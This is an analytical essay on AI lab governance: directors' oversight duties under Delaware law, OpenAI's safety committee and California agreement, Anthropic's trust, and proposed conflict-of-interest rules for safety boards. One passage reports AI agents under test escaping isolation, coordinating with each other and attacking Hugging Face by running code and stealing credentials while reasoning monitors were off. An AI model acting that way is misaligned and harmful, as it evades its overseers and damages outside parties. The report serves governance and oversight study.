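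The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million because its employees failed to report suspicious transactions. The court held that directors breach the duty of oversight in either of two ways:

- They make no attempt to set up any system of reporting or controls.
- They set one up but consciously fail to monitor it, and so do not learn of problems that need their attention.

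In both cases the plaintiff must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job. The court treated the breach as disloyalty, so a company's charter cannot spare directors from paying damages for it. AmSouth's directors won because the bank had compliance staff, training and regular reports to the board. The failure of that system did not prove bad faith.

### Ice cream and aircraft

Plaintiffs nearly always lost oversight cases until *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019, which arose from a listeria outbreak at Blue Bell that killed three people and led the company to recall all its products. Inspectors had found problems at its plants for years, and its own tests had detected listeria. Managers knew this, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of it. The board had no food safety committee, no schedule for discussing food safety, and no rule requiring managers to report on it.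 The court also doubted the independence of one director, W. J. Rankin.

The company pointed out that it had to follow food safety regulations and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The court thought this was not enough. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the directors had to try to monitor it themselves.

The Boeing case followed two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Judge Morgan Zurn allowed the stockholders' claim to proceed in 2021. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, employees' safety complaints had no route to the directors, and the board treated the first crash largely as a publicity problem. The most damaging allegation was that a senior director falsely told reporters that the board had met promptly after the first crash and considered grounding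 the aircraft. From this, Zurn inferred that the directors knew what they should have done. Insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement.

An AI laboratory's directors could hardly deny that safety is critical to their business. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company's filing for its share sale warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Blue Bell and Boeing worked under detailed safety regulation, and courts are less willing to punish directors for overlooking a danger that no law covers. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to reach its customers. The full board had heard nothing about cybersecurity for about two years, but the plaintiffs had not shown that the company broke the law or that the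 directors acted in bad faith.

California has since narrowed this gap. Under a state law, SB 53, large AI developers must publish a safety framework and can face penalties for breaking it. Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that OpenAI has limited its exposure by writing a separate Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53 that is narrower than its Preparedness Framework. For example, the newer framework largely leaves out models that OpenAI uses only internally. If so, a board that ignored the Preparedness Framework might break a public promise without giving stockholders a legal violation to cite.

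### How a private obligation could prove bad faith

Plaintiffs seldom have direct evidence of what directors knew, so they usually work from minutes and emails. An agenda that never mentions safety may mean that directors deliberately avoided asking, which is bad faith, but it may also mean that they overlooked the risk or trusted management to handle it, which is not.

A director's private obligation can make deliberate avoidance the most likely explanation for a failure to consider a safety warning. Suppose the chair of a safety committee receives a yearly fee from a chip supplier and twice removes a staff warning from the agenda. The chair could plausibly say that the item was not ready if there were no fee, but the fee gives a judge reason to infer that the chair wanted to avoid a delay. In its 2006 Disney decision, the Delaware Supreme Court gave three examples of bad faith: acting for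 a purpose other than the company's interest, intending to break the law, and consciously ignoring a known duty. The fee suggests an improper purpose, and the removals show that the chair knew about the warning.

The fee would prove little on its own, because a director who never saw the warning could not have ignored it. It is also evidence against only the chair, since the other members can honestly say they knew of neither the fee nor the warning. Stockholders who want to sue on the company's behalf must normally cast doubt on at least half the board, so they may fail even with strong evidence against the chair. The board itself could still sue, as HMG did, if it found out.

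### What OpenAI's board was told before November 2023

Unlike Blue Bell's board, OpenAI's board in 2023 asked about safety, but it could not rely on the answers. In the podcast interview where she discussed the Startup Fund, Helen Toner said that Sam Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked or what needed to change.

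The journalist Keach Hagey reports in her 2025 book about Altman that in late 2022 he told directors that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three disputed features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one. Hagey also reports that a director learned from an employee, after a board meeting, that Microsoft had tested an early version of the model in India without the joint board's approval.

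Much of the evidence that led to Altman's removal also reached the directors informally. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying. It drew largely on material from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The board removed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, after most of the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for his reinstatement, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left.

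Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, notes that an independent review attributed the removal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. The new chair, Bret Taylor, and fellow director Larry Summers cited that review when they publicly rejected Toner's account in 2024. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders cannot check how the reviewers treated the GPT-4 approvals.

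The review's finding is compatible with Toner's complaint. A board can lose trust in a chief executive partly because his statements about safety reviews were wrong, without believing that any product is dangerous. Toner is not a neutral witness, since she voted for the removal and says Altman tried to push her off the board. But her account of the missing approvals is specific, and OpenAI could refute it by publishing the documents.

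If her account is right, a board can meet its legal duty of oversight and still fail to oversee the company in practice. OpenAI had safety processes, and its directors asked about them and checked at least one answer, which is ample under *Stone*. But most of their information came through the person they supervised.

### The California agreement, clause by clause

OpenAI first set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as one of the four directors leading it, according to OpenAI (2024). He left that September, as Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*, reported. The agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with the company a year later made the committee's position harder to change. The clauses that bear most on private obligations are these:

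| Clause | Requirement | What outsiders knew by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | On safety and security, directors consider only the mission | The provision is in the PBC's charter, but OpenAI has not explained its scope |
| 9 | The SSC remains a nonprofit committee, with an approval right set out in a contract with the PBC | The contract is not public |
| 10 | The SSC's chair stays off the PBC's board but may attend its meetings | Zico Kolter is the chair |
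| 11 | The SSC can require safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it | Kolter testified to two formal requests for delay |
| 14 | Within a year, one more director serves only the nonprofit | Paul Christiano joined in September 2026 |
| 15 | Most PBC directors are independent, in the PBC board's own judgment | OpenAI has not said who counts as independent |
| 16 | OpenAI has "robust" conflict policies, and the PBC has three committees made up only of independent directors | OpenAI has published neither the details nor the members' names |
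| 21 | Directors on both boards take yearly training in their duties | Nobody has publicly confirmed that it took place |

Delaware's attorney general obtained largely the same terms.

Clause 8 governs directors' reasons, which nobody else can see. A director who considers revenue when voting for a release breaches the clause, but the minutes will record only the vote. Evidence of a private stake would therefore be even more useful under Clause 8 than in an ordinary oversight case.

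Clause 9 leaves unclear what happens if the SSC's vote on a release is tied. An "effective approval right" seems to require the committee's consent, so a tie would stop the release. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, which predates the agreement, management decides and the committee may step in, so a tie would let the release go ahead. Recusing a member would therefore have opposite effects under the two readings. The answer is probably in the contract with the PBC or in a board resolution of 15 September 2024 that lists the SSC's powers, neither of which is public. California is entitled to a copy of the contract.

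Clauses 10 and 14 reduce conflicting duties and also protect against removal by stockholders. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that the PBC's stockholders can remove its directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Kolter and Christiano have no PBC seats to lose, so they can vote for a halt without that risk.

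But these two directors also fall outside the independence test in clause 15, which applies only to the PBC's board. Clause 16 requires members of the PBC's audit, pay and nominating committees to be independent, but not members of the SSC. Kolter co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for security flaws, so he could have a business interest in how laboratories test their models. The tie is public, and no public evidence suggests that it has affected the committee's work, but the agreement does not require anyone to judge whether it matters.

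The training in clause 21 comes partly from the PBC's chief compliance officer, who works for the business the nonprofit is supposed to control. Outside counsel also takes part, which helps.

The nonprofit has no stockholders who could sue over its directors' failures, but the attorneys general can. Not For Private Gain argues that they could intervene if the SSC allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, and California's agreement gives them regular meetings with OpenAI where they can ask about such decisions. In an ordinary company, stockholders who profit from a release would be unlikely to object to it until something went wrong.

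### The committee at work

Kolter's testimony in May 2026 is the best evidence that the SSC uses its powers. He described delays the committee had caused and said that nobody at OpenAI had pushed back. Management may respect the committee, or the committee may never have asked for a major sacrifice. Outsiders can't tell which because they don't know when the delays happened, which models they affected, or why.

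Its hardest known test came two months later. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing in isolation had found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They ran code on its servers and stole credentials. OpenAI did not realise its own models were responsible until a week later, after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

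One warning had come on 27 June, when staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests did not need to be stopped. Another came on 4 July, when the agents crashed an internal server. Testing resumed three days later, after a repair. The monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on these tests.

Managers at Blue Bell also had warnings that never reached the board, and the lack of any reporting system decided that case. OpenAI has the SSC, but it has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier incidents. If nobody did, the committee's power to halt a release was useless, because the harm came from a model still in testing. If somebody did, the question is how its members responded. OpenAI says the SSC is overseeing the investigation, which is sensible, but the committee may have to examine its own conduct.

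The critics also doubt that the committee has enough staff. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to oversee the PBC. Not For Private Gain also quotes Taylor's testimony that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". A committee without staff must rely on the PBC's employees, as the 2023 board relied on Altman.

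OpenAI has responded partly by appointing Christiano. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit now calls itself, described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but according to the foundation's notice he is a director of the nonprofit and only a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. The nonprofit therefore has the two directors without PBC seats that Delaware required. California's clause calls for a "current" director. Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed, but his appointment seems to serve the clause's purpose.

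He is also a good example of what the agreement misses. He remains a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced models, and he will recuse himself there from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. The recusal protects the government's work from his duty to OpenAI, but it doesn't address what he may already have learned at the center about rival laboratories' models and might be unable to share with the SSC. He also once shared a house with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. That tie is public and may be harmless, but none of the clauses in the table would have revealed it.

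The more ordinary difficulty for the other directors on both boards is the prospect of profit. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor, told Stokel-Walker that with so many of them on the commercial board, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The nonprofit also has a financial interest, because it held 26% of the PBC after the restructuring and a right to more shares if the share value rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this interest favours speed. Rules on directors' conflicts cannot deal with it because it belongs to the nonprofit rather than to its directors.

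### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, which became a listed company on 19 November 2026, has a special body above its board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust's five trustees do not run the company or decide releases. Their main power is to elect and remove four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders elect the other three through a single special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). If most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes follow those of the public stockholders. The founders lose this power once the company that holds the share has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days (Lichtenberg).

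Before the share sale, ordinary stockholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors in the preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) also found that the company's charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote. One of the trust's four board seats was empty in October. If the tie-break survived the share sale, the empty seat would let Dario Amodei, who is both chief executive and a director, decide whenever the six sitting directors split three to three, including on whether to halt a model he wanted to release.

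The trust's majority is also less secure than it looks. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, describes a check on one designated seat among the trust's four. If the trustees choose a director for that seat, or remove one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to an employee vote. If the founders' side won that seat, it would have four of the seven, counting its own three. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, probably has this in mind when he concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

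The employee vote is in tension with the rules on trustees' financial interests. Anthropic says that trustees hold no equity in the company and take no share of its profits. These rules are meant to keep financial interest out of the choice of directors, but the decision on the designated seat can pass to employees, many of whom own stock. In 2023, OpenAI's staff, many of whom also had stock at stake, reversed their board's most important decision. Anthropic has given its employees a formal vote, but over only one seat.

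Trustees choose their own successors, in consultation with Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The trust's power over the board has no expiry date, but Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that a large enough supermajority of stockholders can alter the trust without the trustees' consent. An older critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that the company had not published the details. If the founders' share counts toward the supermajority, no such change can pass without them, which protects the trust from outside investors but not from the founders. The critique also notes that the company and groups of its stockholders can enforce the trust agreement. Neither attorney general has obtained terms for Anthropic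 like those for OpenAI, and the public has no representative with a similar role.

Directors elected by the trust have the ordinary duties of a PBC's board, so they must weigh stockholders' returns even in safety decisions, where OpenAI's charter forbids considering them. Frazier saw no explicit requirement in the prospectus that management refer releases to the board, and Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management.

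Anthropic's listing subjects it to outside rules on conflicts of interest, with some gaps. Nasdaq requires an audit committee or another independent board body to review deals with related parties, and its rule on disclosing third-party payments to directors now applies. But the founders' voting power makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which Nasdaq exempts from its rules requiring a majority of independent directors and independent pay and nominating committees. Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic with computing power, hold stock without ordinary voting rights. US disclosure rules identify large stockholders as related parties by their voting stock, so a supplier that held only non-voting shares might not count as one, even if its contracts depended heavily on a release.

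### Other developers

Most other AI companies have no comparable body. Google's 2025 safety framework relied on internal councils, and Microsoft's framework left the final decision to executives or their delegates. Elon Musk's xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024.

In December 2025 Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or stated which capabilities would make them pause development.

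The researchers scored what companies had written down, so a careful company with a vague document would do badly. But the missing thresholds matter for oversight whatever the company does in private. Directors are liable under *Stone* if they knowingly ignore a problem, and a threshold makes it clear when they have one. Without it, a director who would prefer not to delay a model can say that the results were ambiguous.

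### What these structures catch

The table applies OpenAI's agreement and Anthropic's arrangements to the five kinds of private obligation.

| Private obligation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Promise about a vote | Conflicts with clause 8, but no clause requires a director to report it | Trustees can remove their own director if they find out |
| Pay from a third party | Clause 15 covers PBC directors if their board thinks the pay matters; conflict policies are unpublished | Nasdaq's rule covers pay for board service; the published limits on trustees concern Anthropic's own stock and profits |
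| Confidentiality agreement | No specific clause | No specific rule |
| Personal tie | Left to the PBC board, which may not know of it | Trustees may hold no stock but may have friends who do |
| Duty to another organisation | Clauses 10, 14 and 21 address seats on both OpenAI boards; outside jobs are left to the PBC board | Investors' partners may serve as directors |

Both companies' tests focus on financial interests in the company and positions within it. These are worth controlling, and a list can define them precisely. But Zilis would have passed nearly every test in the table, and a rule against owning stock would not have revealed who the father of her children was.

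Anthropic's trust has a milder example. Its chair, Neil Shah, was a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. GiveWell's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chair of its board. Delaware's judges would probably consider this tie weak, and nothing suggests that it has influenced a decision. But the trustees' work includes deciding whether directors are supervising the Amodeis properly, and trustees who own no stock could still be close to the Amodeis.

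Secrecy agreements are the hardest obligations to detect because some of them forbid signers from disclosing that they exist. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign such agreements, which also barred them from criticising the company, and it could cancel the equity of those who refused. It has since released former employees from them. Anthropic acknowledged the same year that some of its severance agreements had also barred people from criticising it. A former employee still bound by such an agreement could join a rival's board or a trust while holding no stock, outside pay or second board seat, and be unable to tell colleagues why they would not discuss their old employer's safety record.

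## Disclosure and recusal rules for a board that decides on AI safety

Nine rules could help a board detect secrecy agreements and other private obligations. Judges, medical regulators and scientific panels already follow versions of some of these rules. The rules have to suit safety decisions, which differ from the company deals that most conflict-of-interest rules cover.

### How safety decisions differ from deals

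The judge in the HMG case could compare a price with appraisals, but the release of an AI model has no such price, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Conflict-of-interest rules for safety decisions therefore have to work before the board votes.

The people at risk are different too. Towers Watson's stockholders could sue over the terms of their merger, but if a released model helps someone break into a hospital's computers, the patients have no claim as stockholders. Someone else therefore has to be able to check the directors' conflicts on their behalf.

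Boards negotiate mergers over months but may have only days to decide whether to halt a model, and warnings can reach them late. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, point out that in May OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised activity behind the Hugging Face attack but did not grasp its wider significance until July. A board that learns of a danger that late has little time to settle which directors are conflicted.

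Experts without ties to a laboratory are scarce, and much of what those with ties know is secret. A director who knows about a rival's failed safeguard may therefore be unable to explain the conflict to colleagues, as a director with a stake in a property deal could.

### A signed statement, kept up to date

Under the first rule, every nominee would sign a statement that no agreement or promise prevents them from telling the board, or a lawyer acting for it, about any tie that bears on its safety decisions. On an ordinary questionnaire about directors' ties, someone who has promised silence and someone with nothing to report both leave the line blank. A nominee who can't sign the statement reveals only that a problem exists, which is enough for the board to ask for more before the appointment. The statement would also have covered Zilis's promise, which she probably made after joining OpenAI's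 board, because a director who has signed can't accept a new secrecy agreement without making the statement false.

No body discussed here requires exactly this. The closest example is the panel of up to 60 scientists that advises the European Union's AI Office, which enforces much of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires applicants to declare any interest that could compromise their independence or reasonably appear to, including relevant facts about close family. The panel's secretariat publishes appointees' declarations. But a promise of secrecy isn't obviously an "interest", so an applicant could honestly leave one out.

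Disclosure rules make it harder to recruit directors. Many former laboratory staff no longer have copies of the agreements they signed, and a careful lawyer would advise them not to sign a statement about terms they cannot check. A board would have to pay someone to read old contracts and ask former employers for permission to disclose them, which could delay an appointment by weeks.

Declarations also go out of date, as Karnofsky's did when his wife helped to found a competitor. The second rule therefore requires directors to report changes within five working days, and in any case before they next read safety papers. European experts must update their declarations whenever circumstances change, but the regulation sets no deadline. In the United States, the Courthouse Ethics and Transparency Act of 2022 generally gives judges up to 45 days to report share trades, but a laboratory can finish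 testing a model and release it in less time.

A short deadline will produce a lot of trivial reports. The board can reduce them by listing the organisations that matter, such as the company's rivals, investors, large suppliers and customers, and any group campaigning for or against its releases. Directors would then report ties to those organisations and to the people who run them.

### A lawyer whom management cannot dismiss

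The third rule creates a permanent post, conflicts counsel, for the kind of independent lawyer who could have protected Zilis's secret. The lawyer's contract would need to explicitly allow keeping the details from the other directors, because a lawyer who acts for a board normally has to share such information with the whole board.

Committees of directors often hire their own lawyers, so this rule adapts an existing practice. It is unclear whether OpenAI's nonprofit has even an ordinary lawyer of its own, and Not For Private Gain wants the company to say whether it does in the first yearly mission report it must publish under its agreements with the attorneys general. The counsel should answer to the directors who sit only on the nonprofit's board, since management has the most to gain from knowing a director's secrets.

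The other directors then have to follow advice that nobody can explain to them. If counsel says that a colleague must miss an important vote, they can't tell whether the advice is sound or too cautious. A second lawyer could review disputed cases, but that would add expense and let one more person know the secret.

### Someone else decides who is independent

OpenAI's PBC directors judge one another's independence, and two of Zilis's friends helped decide whether she stayed. The fourth rule has an outsider judge directors' independence instead. The best evidence for this rule is the experience of American federal judges.

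Section 455 of the federal judicial code requires judges to withdraw from any case in which someone might reasonably question their impartiality. They must also withdraw if they, their spouse or a minor child at home has a financial interest in one of the parties, "however small", so nobody has to argue about whether a shareholding is material, as they would under Delaware corporate law. After full disclosure, the litigants may waive a problem of appearances, but not a financial interest. A judge who discovers such an interest after putting substantial time into a case can often keep the case by selling the shares.

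The rule is strict and clear, but judges have often broken it. A *Wall Street Journal* investigation found that 131 judges had heard 685 cases involving companies in which they or their families owned stock, according to the ABA Journal's *131 federal judges oversaw cases*. The Hill's *131 federal judges failed to recuse themselves from cases* reports that about two-thirds of the rulings favoured the judge's financial interest. That figure may not show bias, because large companies could win that often before any judge. But 61 judges also traded shares in a party while its case was under way, according to *Justice Roberts gets it wrong* by CREW, a watchdog group that campaigns on government ethics.

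Judges are responsible for checking their own holdings, and the challenged judge usually rules on a request to withdraw. The rule was clear, but judges still missed violations. The *Journal*'s reporters could find them because judges have to file lists of their investments, which the reporters compared with court records.

An AI company could appoint a retired judge or government ethics official, for a fixed term, to review each safety committee member for conflicts of interest. The reviewer's finding would stand unless the other directors overturned it in writing and sent a copy to the regulator. The board would keep the final authority that Delaware law gives it, but the regulator would see any lenient decision. The committee could also adopt the federal rule for judges on shares, which would bar members from holding individual shares in AI companies or their suppliers. That rule exempts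 ordinary investment funds, and the company could do the same.

An outside reviewer knows less about a director than the director's colleagues do and may misjudge a friendship. Whoever appoints the reviewer also gains some influence over who votes. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an independent body to judge laboratories' governance, with safeguards that would help here. Its members would serve fixed three-year terms, and no contributor would supply more than a fifth of its budget.

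### Withdrawal from papers and staff

Altman's recusals covered the decision to proceed and the final terms. Under the fifth rule, a director who withdraws would also not receive the papers, join the discussion or have any contact with staff about the matter. Before withdrawing, the director could answer factual questions in writing, and the answers would go into the committee's file.

Medical researchers already separate people from information in this way. In many large drug trials, an independent data monitoring board reviews the results while the trial is still running and can recommend stopping it. 2006 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration advises the drug company to have an independent statistician prepare the figures and to keep its own staff from seeing how each group of patients is doing, so its managers can't press the board about those results.

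The arrangement protects the board only from the company's staff, so the members' own ties to the company still matter. In 1999 the monitoring board for a trial of the painkiller Vioxx saw that patients taking it had serious heart problems more often than patients on an older drug, and let the trial continue. Harlan Krumholz and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* in 2007 that the board's chair had family holdings worth about $70,000 in the manufacturer, Merck, and received a Merck consulting contract shortly before the trial ended. Nobody has shown that these ties affected the decision. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, after the monitoring board of a later trial recommended stopping that trial.

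The federal rule for judges also disqualifies any judge with personal knowledge of the disputed facts. This makes sense in court, where witnesses supply the facts and lawyers can cross-examine them. On a safety committee, the director who knows most may be the only source of the facts, so the committee loses more when that director withdraws. The director's written answers can provide some of that information, but not anything a contract forbids them to disclose.

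A chief executive can't withdraw from safety altogether, so staff could send the same version of their reports to the committee and the chief executive at the same time. An internal audit team could check that this happens. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes such a team as independent of senior management and reporting directly to the board. He thinks it could give directors a more accurate picture of risk and serve as a contact for whistleblowers, but warns that it adds friction and that management can capture it.

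### Substitutes and tied votes

The sixth rule is to name substitutes in advance, because in the voting example only an independent substitute restored the committee's original chance of halting a release. The EU's panel keeps a reserve list of qualified applicants and can give a conflicted expert's task to another member. Delaware law lets a company's board name alternates for an absent or disqualified committee member, but they must already be directors. An AI company would therefore have to elect one or two extra directors, vet them like the others and keep them informed. It should also fix the order in which they serve, so that nobody can pick a substitute after learning what the vote is about. The drawbacks are a larger board and more people who know its secrets.

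If the substitutes run out, the committee may split evenly, so the seventh rule is that a tie blocks the release. When the US Supreme Court ties, the lower court's ruling stands by default. OpenAI's published documents don't make clear what happens in a tie.

If the board ties, blocking the release is the better default when it can't be undone but a delay can. However, a delayed model might have fixed a security flaw in the one already on the market, and two stubborn members could hold up a safe product. A second vote within fourteen days, after an outside test of the disputed point, would limit these problems. A second tie should still block the release, or the members who favour it could get it approved by waiting.

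### A register, and a penalty for silence

*Who Can Say No?* argues that laboratories should record consequential decisions before acting on them. The record would cover five things:

- the source of the evidence;
- the people who objected in advance, and their reasons;
- the person who made the decision;
- whether anyone could still stop or reverse it;
- the outcome.

Under one proposal, an outside supervisor would read the whole record, and the public would see a summary. The record would name anyone who overrode a warning, but only the supervisor would know who gave it, so that junior staff could object safely. The proposal also includes publishing how many decisions changed after a challenge. On this view, an honest statement that a laboratory has never stopped anything would be better than a description of its process.

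The four authors, three of whom disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, present their fifty historical precedents as illustrations, not proof. They also concede that a contract with a supervisor binds only the laboratories that sign it. But a single laboratory could start keeping the register now without anyone else's agreement.

The eighth rule adds to the five items the name of any director who withdrew, the general reason, the substitute's name and any occasion when directors overruled the outside reviewer. A regulator, such as the attorneys general who already oversee OpenAI's nonprofit, could read every entry, and the public could see yearly totals. These records would reveal patterns, such as a director who never withdraws or a committee member who withdraws before every major release. But directors may write entries to protect themselves. Rosenbacke and colleagues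 want reviewers to judge how a decision was made instead of how it turned out, because people who fear blame choose whatever is easiest to defend.

The ninth rule is a penalty for failing to disclose an interest. Britain makes it a crime for a director to fail to declare an interest in a deal that the company has already entered, and the EU can dismiss an expert who breaks its panel's rules. For a safety committee, the penalty should include removal, repayment of fees and a fresh vote on every decision the director influenced. The fresh vote matters most because it is the only part that protects outsiders. But a harsh penalty gives a director who discovers an old omission a reason to hide it, so the rule should be much more lenient with anyone who corrects the record before someone else finds the error.

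| Rule | Where something similar exists | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Signed statement about secrecy | Declarations of interest on the EU's AI panel | Asking about promises of silence |
| Updates within five working days | EU panel, without a deadline; US judges' share trades, within 45 days | The short deadline |
| Confidential conflicts counsel | Board committees' own lawyers | Counsel may withhold the details from other directors |
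| Outside judgement of independence | EU panel's secretariat manages conflicts | Applying it to company directors |
| Withdrawal from papers and staff | Limits on access to interim results in drug trials | Applying it to a director's recusal |
| Named substitutes | EU reserve list; Delaware committee alternates | Independent alternates in a fixed order |
| A tie blocks release | Possibly OpenAI's unpublished contract | A published rule |
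| Register open to a regulator | EU panel publishes declarations | Recording each withdrawal from a safety decision |
| Penalty for silence | British criminal law; dismissal from the EU panel | Voting again on past decisions |

### Privacy and leaks

These rules would require directors to disclose relationships, debts and old contracts, some of which involve people who never chose to join a board. Zilis had good reason to protect her children. The conflicts counsel is the main way to protect privacy, because the board usually needs to know only how strong a tie is and which decisions it affects.

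Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, note that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interest in a searchable database, while the UN's climate panel has a standing committee review its experts' declarations in confidence. Publication suits payments and shareholdings, but family ties are better reviewed in confidence, even though the public then has to trust the reviewers.

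A collection of directors' secrets would also attract spies and blackmailers. An adversary could use even a plain list of who can halt a model to decide whom to pressure, and Rosenbacke and colleagues make the same point about publishing governance arrangements. Counsel should therefore keep few details and store them away from the company's systems, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. But if nobody on the board's side knows a director's secret, the director has to face a blackmailer alone.

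### Fewer experts

The FDA has long struggled to find experts without industry ties for the advisory committees that recommend whether to approve drugs, because many of the best specialists have worked for drug companies. A criminal statute, 18 USC 208, bars government advisers from matters that affect their finances, but an official may grant a waiver after certifying in writing that the need for the expert outweighs the conflict. In 2007 Congress made the agency reduce its waivers year by year, and officials complained that seats became harder to fill. Congress dropped the limits in 2012.

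A 2006 study by Peter Lurie and colleagues in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* examined FDA drug advisory committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one member disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but only 1% of members were recused. Excluding everyone with a conflict would have made the votes less favourable to the drugs but would not have changed any result. Genevieve Pham-Kanter's 2014 study of nearly 1,400 members found that those with ties only to the company whose drug was under review tended to vote for it, while those who also had ties to its competitors did not.

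Conflicts of interest are more likely to change the result of a close vote. In February 2005 a 32-member FDA advisory committee voted 17–15 that Vioxx could return to the market and 17–13 that a similar drug, Bextra, should stay on it. The *New York Times* found that ten members had ties to the makers of these drugs. Without their votes, the committee would have decided 14–8 against Vioxx and 12–8 against Bextra. The FDA nevertheless had Bextra withdrawn two months later, and Vioxx never returned.

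People who design AI panels disagree about how to respond to the shortage. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended admitting experts with industry ties but allowing no more than three in each working group. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties thinks this kind of compromise can't work. Its paper *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* argues that AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics, so the European Commission can't "actively manage" conflicts on the EU's panel and must avoid them.

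A safety committee can satisfy both sides better than a large panel can. It needs perhaps seven voters, including substitutes, without serious conflicts, and it can hear from any number of conflicted experts if they leave before the discussion. Some voters will then understand the technology less well than the witnesses. If the company can't find enough qualified people, it could grant a written waiver, as the FDA does, but Pham-Kanter's results suggest refusing one to anyone tied only to the company whose model is under review.

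### Rules used against safety-minded directors

People who worry about AI risk often share employers, homes and funders. A company that wanted fewer objections could use strict conflict rules to exclude directors likely to object. If a release goes ahead by default, each recusal also makes a halt less likely. Philanthropic funding is the hardest case, because a few wealthy donors pay for much of the AI safety research and some have also invested in AI companies.

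The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI in February 2026 from more than 2,600 applicants. Members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, according to the UN's *FAQ*, but the resolution that set up the panel did not specify how the panel would decide its own procedures. Governments set the conflict policies of the UN's climate panel and its biodiversity counterpart, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

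In July, Tucker and colleagues complained that the panel's first report omitted the amounts and conditions of its funding and the interests of individual members. The report did name the funders, which were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Tucker and colleagues stressed that these omissions were not evidence of capture, and asked for published declarations and a standing committee with rules on recusal. One of the critics had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel.

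On 21 September the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face attack that assessed OpenAI's conduct. Four days later Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, an article for the British news outlet Byline Times, that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, which confirms that ties existed but not that they changed anything the panel wrote. If the UN had published individual declarations in July, readers could have weighed those ties when the brief came out.

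Another member of the panel, Joelle Barral, is a Google DeepMind executive. AFP's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026) quotes her as saying that "investing in fear is not that helpful". She may well be right, and nothing suggests that she was speaking for her employer. But a rule that excluded researchers with philanthropic grants and kept laboratory executives would be hard to defend. The EU's rule instead bars a provider's employees and anyone whose contract with a provider could affect their independence, and it does not specifically address grants from a provider's donors.

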